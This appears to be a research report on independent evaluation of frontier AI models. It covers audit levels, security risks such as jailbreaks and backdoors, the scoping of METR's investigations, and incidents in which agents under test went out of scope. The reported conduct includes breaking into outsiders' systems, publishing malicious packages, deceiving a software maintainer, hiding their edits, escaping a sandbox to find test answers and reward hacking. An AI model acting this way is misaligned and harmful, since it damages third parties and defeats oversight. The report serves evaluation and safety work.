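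AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Auditors would take apart a sample of computer chips to look for tampering, and pay bounties to whistleblowers who revealed hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. This goes far beyond checking a chatbot, and few buyers would need it.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. With significant early investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Both dates look optimistic, because these audits require access to all of a company's models and outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to one. They recommend AAL-1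 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### What developers fear

Developers have reasons for caution that even an honest evaluator can't remove. The fullest list is in a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies. Google supported the project, though the report does not necessarily represent its views. Google develops models and so has an interest in how tightly evaluators are controlled. According to Casper and colleagues, it told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. The RUSI report nonetheless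 argues for matching the precautions to the access instead of imposing blanket restrictions.

Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks:

- **Model theft:** somebody obtains a working copy, either by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** somebody learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
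- **Model manipulation:** somebody alters the model, for instance by adding a hidden backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** somebody gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** somebody reveals sensitive information by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an evaluator's login or key.
- **Access persistence:** access continues after the agreed period, and somebody exploits it.

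They set these risks against types of access in a matrix. Their summary gives six types and a later table gives seven, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results. A rating is high if the access is a primary means of causing the harm and the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if it contributes only a little or indirectly. A dash marks a combination they consider not applicable.

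| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accident | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings, such as hidden instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
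| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

The full matrix also has a column for weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real-world harm, which the report treats as a possible outcome of the other risks. The ratings are the experts' judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Many of their examples come from settings other than third-party evaluation, so the matrix is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

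#### Reading the internals: theft

The rating for theft by somebody who can read the model's internals is high, because copying the weights is enough to copy the model. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes. An evaluator with an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second could copy it in under five hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, copying it would take about six months. An honest evaluator could still read test results easily at that speed, so the limit would hinder them little.

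Hurel and colleagues propose three kinds of controls. Technical controls include environments from which nobody can export files, and secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden even while programs use it. Procedural controls include screening the evaluator's staff and reviewing logs of their sessions. Contractual controls would protect the developer's intellectual property and require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards. In this case, Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for the technical controls, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for the rest.

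#### Prompts and answers: jailbreaks

The rating for jailbreaks by somebody who can only send prompts is also high. It reflects how much an attacker depends on that kind of access. It does not measure how much danger one more evaluator would add, which is what a developer deciding whether to admit one needs to know. The difference matters here because every paying customer can already send prompts, and the developer may have hired the evaluator to find jailbreaks.

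For a product already on sale, the evaluator's ability to send prompts adds very little danger. The extra danger comes from the evaluator's notes, which may include a list of prompts that reliably defeat the safeguards. Anyone who stole the list could use it until the developer fixed the problem. The proposed controls, which include a limited period for the attacks and agreed rules for reporting and disclosing findings, suit this danger better than the rating does. The danger is greater before release, since the evaluator may have a version that no customer can use.

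The same distinction matters for the medium rating for theft by prompts. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated querying to imitate its models. Such querying does not require an evaluator's account. But an evaluator may have much higher usage limits than a customer, so it is reasonable to review the pattern of queries, which is another of the report's controls.

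### Evaluators as targets

Somebody may steal from even a trustworthy evaluator, as McGrew warned about penetration testers. METR (2026) describes two incidents of its own that show how this can happen to AI evaluators.

The first began in March 2026, when a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. The researcher had deliberately put the control page on the internet, behind a Google login. AI had written much of the page's code, and a flaw silently switched the login off, leaving the page open to anyone for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for the key that METR used to run public models, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

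METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work looks suspicious, since large evaluations use enormous amounts of computing and produce many strange error messages. Nobody was paying the bill, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data through its public transcript viewer. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had probed the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or obtained non-public data.

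METR wrote its account of the incidents itself, and several AI companies saw it before publication and suggested minor wording changes. But Calif, METR's outside security consultant, checked the findings on the March theft. METR had reason to play the incidents down, since its work depends on developers trusting it with secrets, but it called them near-misses and published embarrassing details.

METR sorts its data into four categories, from published results up to developers' most sensitive secrets, such as model architectures and release dates. The researcher in the March incident had no access to the upper two categories, so the stolen key gave access only to models that the public could already use. Least privilege, the rule that people should have only the access their work requires, limited the damage to a large bill. The same attacker could have done far more harm with a key to a model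 without safeguards.

In May the same rule was less effective because somebody had sorted the data wrongly, leaving some from sensitive models in the database that was exposed. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a security lead and set up monitoring for unusual use of keys. A developer could reasonably ask for such measures before granting access, and Hurel and colleagues suggest making security assessments of evaluators mandatory.

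### Access without a copy

The comparison with penetration testing weakens once someone copies a model's weights. When Tarn's test ends, it can cancel the tester's login, change the passwords and repair the flaws in the report. If a thief steals the report a year later, much of it will no longer work. A developer can also cancel an evaluator's login, but it cannot recall copied weights, and the stolen model stays as capable as it was when it was taken. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

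But evaluators seldom need a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator sends instructions to the developer's computers, which run the analysis on the model and return the results. In their comparison of techniques, this allows every white-box method except copying the weights. The evaluator could fine-tune the model, use gradients to search for attacks, or train the classifier for political views.

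Such a service is difficult to design because the results it returns can themselves reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from its token probabilities. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a few weights may be harmless, but sharing certain calculations based on them may let somebody reconstruct the rest. A developer will therefore have to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues want a way to settle disputes about refusals. Under one proposal, evaluators would write their tests using a mock model they could fully access, and the developer would then run those tests on the real one.

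Working on site is simpler and more flexible. Casper and colleagues compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities instead of taking the material away. METR spent six days on site at OpenAI during a 2026 investigation, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", where a few people examine confidential records under strict controls. But on-site work is expensive, and it may let the developer see the test questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments to keep each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with secure enclaves, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

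Time limits would have helped METR, since a key that expired after a week would have been useless to the thief for the remaining two weeks. They are a standard way to stop access from staying open after it is needed, because nobody has to remember to close the account. But developers already give evaluators too little time, and a security rule could become an excuse for giving them less. The time limit should apply to each login and be renewable for as long as the work lasts, so that the evaluation can still take 20 business days or more.

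Least privilege has a similar drawback. It works well when the parties know beforehand what the evaluator will need, as with an agreed set of questions about cyberattacks. An auditor looking for something the company may have hidden cannot list the necessary access in advance, so AAL-3 includes authority to examine any system or decision. The evaluator could start with limited access and request more as the evidence requires, provided somebody answers quickly.

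None of these arrangements protects the people around the test from the model itself, which is a separate risk from theft. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into three organisations' real systems during tests.

Keeping the model on the developer's computers also means the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the tests on the right model. Tarn's tester could check the address of the booking site, but an evaluator who sends instructions to a remote service sees only the responses, which the developer could generate with a more restrained version of the model. At AAL-2, auditors would develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

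## Who decides the scope, and who may talk to whom?

An evaluator who works on a developer's computers has to trust the developer to supply the right model. In most AI evaluations the developer also has a large say in which questions the evaluator asks, and often in what the evaluator may publish.

Clients have the same power in an ordinary penetration test, where it does little harm. Tarn Freight chose its own targets, but it would also suffer most from a flaw the tester missed, and its own directors read the report. If they had left out the booking site to avoid embarrassment, they would mainly have hurt their own company.

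This reasoning weakens when other people rely on the result. A bank that keeps a shaky payment system out of a test saves itself trouble, but its customers and the banks it trades with share the loss if the system fails. An AI model can harm people who have never used it, and its developer can show a favourable evaluation to investors and lawmakers. Even an honest developer can set too lenient a scope, because its staff will tend to propose questions about dangers they have already thought of, which are also the dangers they are most likely to have dealt with.

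### How regulators scope tests of banks

Financial regulators faced this problem before AI evaluators did, and they responded with threat-led tests. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common method for national authorities. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial institutions selected by authorities to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years. Commission Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 contains the detailed rules, and the European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to match them.

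Under DORA, the bank proposes the scope and the authority validates it. The bank lists all its critical or important functions, such as settling payments, and marks the ones it thinks the test should cover. It has to give a reason for each function it leaves out. The bank's board approves the document before the authority sees it. Similarly, under CBEST the firm drafts a scope from its "important business services", and the regulators have to agree to it.

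The bank drafts the scope because it knows its own systems best, but it can't leave out an awkward system without telling its supervisor. It also can't leave out a function just because a supplier runs the machines. Tarn excluded its mail servers because the provider had not agreed to a test, whereas DORA makes the bank responsible for getting its suppliers to take part.

An outside intelligence company then studies who is likely to attack the bank and how. The bank chooses at least three scenarios, and the authority approves the plan of attack. TIBER-EU also gives the testers "flags", which are agreed goals such as gaining the ability to alter a payment. The most significant banks must use outside testers.

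A small "control team" manages the test from inside the bank, and the Delegated Regulation limits knowledge of the test to that team, the board, the testers, the intelligence company and the authority. The control team must consult the authority before telling any of the defenders. If an employee spots the attack, the control team can step in before the response escalates. The US Democratic National Committee had nobody in that role in 2018, when it reported a contractor's phishing test to federal law enforcement.

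The bank has six months from the authority's notice to submit its scope, and the attacks must last at least 12 weeks. The Bank of England's guide to CBEST also allows several months for the intelligence work and attacks combined. Tarn's test took ten working days, but the tester was not trying to stay hidden from a professional security team.

Afterwards the bank and its testers send the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The authority confirms in writing that the test followed the rules, and a bank can receive this confirmation even if its testers reached every flag. The summary and plan are not published, although the Bank of England publishes anonymised accounts of weaknesses that recur in CBEST tests. The arrangement depends on a supervisor who reads the full report on the public's behalf and can insist on repairs. AI evaluation has mostly lacked such a supervisor,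 so evaluators publish their findings instead, and developers negotiate over what is included.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR responded by proposing that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for an investigation of the break-in.

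METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in more detail than most security reports do. The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test's design contributed to their behaviour. The first six resembled questions in METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which could shift some of the blame from the models to the test. It was still worth asking, and METR disclosed that OpenAI had requested it.

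The parties left three topics from METR's proposal off the list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

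OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that the period ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, and METR's evidence supported this. But the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. By 19 July they had administrator rights on the cluster running the software they had used as a message board, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not check because the agents' records from after 13 July were out of scope. Excluding what seemed to be a separate incident therefore left a gap in the evidence about the one METR was investigating.

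The scope grew in other respects. METR had planned two days on site. OpenAI first gave the three investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out in its drafts that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR believes the agents in the final collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. But many of their transcripts had small gaps, so METR estimates that it saw only a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

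OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the engagement's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. In its opening statement, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

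METR depends on good relations with developers, and it discloses in a footnote that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It writes that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A penetration tester who wants repeat business is also tempted to soften a report, but the client who receives that report is the one at risk of being hacked.

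### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 began with reviews of the company's own arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work it does. METR read the unredacted report and assessed both its argument and, against four criteria, the passages that Anthropic planned to remove. METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of the report, from 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

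In May METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research. The original found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had shown METR some evidence that it left out of the report. Unlike in March, the scope of METR's review did not include whether leaving it out was appropriate. A reader of the March and May reviews could easily assume that METR had approved the omissions both times.

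A much larger engagement ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The engagement's terms are useful to compare with those of the OpenAI investigation and of a bank test.

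| Term | OpenAI incident | Acceleration at Anthropic | Bank test under DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Seven questions about agents' behaviour over 18 days | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Several or all critical functions |
| Time | Six days on site | Eleven weeks, with staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | At least 12 weeks of attacks |
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts; 1.2 million message-board entries; talks with nine researchers | About 15 interviews; internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use | Live systems, including suppliers' |
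| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free model use | None, but free model use | The bank pays |
| Who reads the findings | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | The public, after Anthropic's redactions | The authority |

METR refused payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The free model use is a smaller conflict, because METR spent the credits on analysing the data and could not have kept them as income. But relying on free use makes an investigation of this size dependent on the developer's generosity unless somebody else can pay.

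The redactions were a bigger problem in the Anthropic assessment. Anthropic could again remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't weigh those interpretations, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

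Cotra had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who worked on the OpenAI investigation for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the words "verifying" and "auditing" imply more than the science can yet support. An accountant can give a short opinion because readers know which standards it is based on. AI has no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so a short opinion from an AI auditor rests on personal judgement, and other researchers can't improve on that judgement without seeing the evidence. This seems right, and it means that redaction does more harm in AI than in banking. Even so, Anthropic should not necessarily have published everything, because a method for speeding up AI progress could itself be dangerous if others used it.

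Companies can also accept less control. METR's Frontier Risk Report in May covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR wrote each company a private report for it. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version.

### A seat inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms on 15 October and announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

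Sizov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

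On paper, this is a clear improvement on a right to redact anything non-public. But METR's acceleration assessment of 5 November described the broader right, three weeks after Anthropic announced the narrower one. The assessment began in August, so it may have run under older terms. The next few reports will show whether the narrower categories leave more of the evidence unredacted.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and METR's people are too close to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

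METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May it found the company's argument inadequate. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These disagreements are some evidence of independent judgement, but they don't answer Gyges's point about revocable access, which is plainly right. Amodei drew a comparison with the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

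### Contacts as part of the scope

Tarn's signed page lists the people the tester may call, mostly in emergencies. DORA's rules go further and limit who may know about a test. In an AI evaluation, the developer's staff are also a source of evidence. METR asked OpenAI's researchers how they had assembled the data and what they thought had happened, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. Someone therefore has to decide what employees may tell evaluators, through which channel, and who clears sensitive material first.

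OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows that employees' jobs can be at stake. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026 and reported that the case concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers, published an open letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled anything.

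ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called these a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also said that OpenAI's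 communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. An employee could have had a legitimate reason to contact METR and still have broken a rule by sharing more than was permitted. A company could also have a clear general policy on secrets that gives poor guidance on what to tell an invited investigator. Seeing the messages and the policy would help settle the question.

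Whatever the truth of this case, it could affect other employees considerably. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to know what to ask for, and OpenAI's own researchers were best placed to suggest a missing dataset. If they think they could be fired for an unguarded answer, the next investigators will get less help, even if the written terms of their access are the same.

The law gives such employees limited protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, even those the company has invited in. An agreement that names METR as a permitted contact would protect staff better than the statute does,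 provided the agreement also covers what they may say.

### What the law now adds

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to set the scope of an evaluation itself. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the law, or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can demand access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

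This power is stronger than a bank supervisor's power under DORA to validate a scope, because the Commission doesn't need to wait for the developer to propose one. But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI describes the model that drove the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Lawyers can dispute whether an attack on another company's servers still counts as testing, but the Commission's authority is clearest over released models.

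The EU's voluntary code of practice fills in some of what the Act leaves open. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. Signatories also promise to pass the evaluators' reports to the Commission where confidentiality allows, and to let evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. But the developer still chooses the evaluator and negotiates the confidentiality terms, which could bring back most of the redactions.

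American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors and to report how far those assessors were involved before a new model's release. A developer could comply by stating that it had used none. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, to oversee developers. Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit. It is normal for the audited company to pay, both in accounting and under DORA, but this makes the rules on who can choose and dismiss the auditor more important.

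### What it costs to let a regulator choose

The bank timetable would be far too slow for AI. Six months to submit a scope and 12 weeks of attacks add up to almost nine months, before anyone has written a report. A payment system will probably still be in use by then, but an AI model could easily have a successor. METR's *Updates* lists a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR and OpenAI went from an agreement to a published report in four weeks.

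Expertise is scarce as well. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and a government office would have to compete with it and with the developers for the same people. One possible way round this is the CBEST model, in which the Bank of England supervises the scope and conduct of the test while accredited private firms carry out the attacks. A regulator could use METR and similar groups in the same way, which would also deal with Gyges' complaint that the developer can withdraw their access.

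The loss of goodwill is harder to avoid. OpenAI invited METR back twice and gave it far more data than the first agreement required. A company facing a regulator that can fine it may, on its lawyers' advice, answer only the questions on the list. Bank supervisors accept this, but they visit the same banks for years and know roughly what they should find. An AI regulator with a fixed list of questions would also miss anything not anticipated when the list was written, so evaluators need the freedom to investigate unexpected findings.

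For those reasons, officials should not write the whole scope of every AI evaluation. The narrower power in DORA, to see a reason for each exclusion and refuse a bad one, would be much easier to apply to AI evaluations. A regulator could complete this review within days if it had approved a standard set of questions beforehand and had to check only the departures from it. The review also requires less technical skill than designing an evaluation. An official who knew that OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, and that the agents had still been active on the 19th, could have asked why the scope ended on the 13th without reading any transcripts.

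## What happens when the tester is an AI agent?

Agreements like the one between METR and OpenAI set limits for people. A cybersecurity evaluation of an AI model also needs limits for the model, because the model is both the thing being tested and the attacker. To measure how well the model can break into computers, the evaluator gives it some to attack. The developer and evaluator may have a detailed contract about who can use the model and for how long without having settled which systems the model may attack.

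In 2026, models being tested attacked third parties during exercises run by Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The three exercises went wrong in different ways, and the models were only part of the problem.

### Capture the flag

The usual exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge. Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario, such as a job at a made-up company, and hides secret information, called the flag, on another machine. The model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. Tarn Freight's fictitious customer, with the random phrase in the delivery instructions, served the same purpose as the flag. The tester needed permission to attack Tarn's booking site because it was real, but the machines in a capture-the-flag challenge exist only for the challenge, so permission hardly seems to matter as long as the model stays on them.

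Evaluators usually run these challenges with the developer's safeguards off, because they would otherwise learn little about the model itself. When Anthropic later ran the filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 over the records of its challenges, the filters were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the end of the instructions. The models keep their safety training, which, together with the sandbox, is then the main protection for everybody outside the exercise.

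Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these evaluations favour models that persist and find unusual ways round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. In its first review, of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had got into an outsider's systems. A human tester who misjudged the boundary at that rate would probably go a whole career without such an incident.

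### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reported three incidents in July. In September it added a fourth, from January, which it had missed in its first search. The four incidents involved seven runs by four models, all in environments supplied by the evaluation company Irregular. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

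- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and in four separate runs the model found the real company's website and attacked it. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and apparently deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, all of them probably belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked a login, which the model used to get into that company's database.
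- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched neighbouring machines, which belonged to strangers, and broke into one of them. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's machine.

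Much of this was an ordinary scoping failure. Two companies misunderstood each other about what the test machines could reach, and nobody checked before starting. Tarn's signed page excluded anything not on the target list, so a tester who came across a company with a similar name would have known to leave it alone, but the models had no such list. The victims also had no warning and no contact. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

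### AISI's open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it too. In 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

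In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

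The agents never tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so no barrier failed. The gaps were in the instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or trick people, because it had not been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such instructions. Some prompts also contained errors that led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. In other runs, the agent went out of scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior". The term fits the runs with faulty prompts better than those in which a permitted solution was available.

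AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Three days after the out-of-scope actions began, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour.

### OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI ran its evaluation in a sandbox without direct internet access, where agents could fetch software only through an internal server. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

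OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different route.

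Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI first found evidence that its agents might have been the intruder on 20 July, and told the public a day later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just described a separate incident, in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

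In penetration testing, stop conditions exist for situations like that of 27 June. GSA's testers, for instance, must stop and get approval before resuming. OpenAI's staff looked for a reason to stop and did not find one. Under its new procedure, which reverses that default, OpenAI expects responders to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also plans to settle who decides on a pause and who approves a restart.

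### Four causes

The same four causes appear in all three cases, but in different proportions.

| | Missing instructions | Isolation | Unsolvable tasks | Misconduct by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No list of permitted systems; a false statement that there was no internet | Open by mistake | Two models lost their targets partway through | Explained away signs that systems were real; did not ask who had authorised the attack |
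| AISI | No ban on approaching or deceiving real people | Open on purpose | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Invented people to deceive a maintainer |
| OpenAI | Generic prompts, without the limits in its products' prompts | Closed, but agents broke through | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Looked for the answers instead of doing the task |

Better isolation would have been enough in Anthropic's case. Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Isolation is a less complete solution for AISI, which wanted its agents to have some access, and for OpenAI, whose agents got past its existing isolation.

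Unsolvable tasks seem to matter more than their share of a test would suggest. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of OpenAI's evaluation but 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed on their message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may only be very hard, though the people who built the test say that a fraction may be impossible. A human tester who can't get in writes that in the report and still gets paid, but an agent that has learned to keep going until it finds the flag has no equally good way to finish.

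Training can make this worse. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded a model for working around a broken task. One task required a post on a test website to show a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The model gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI also found that this sort of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

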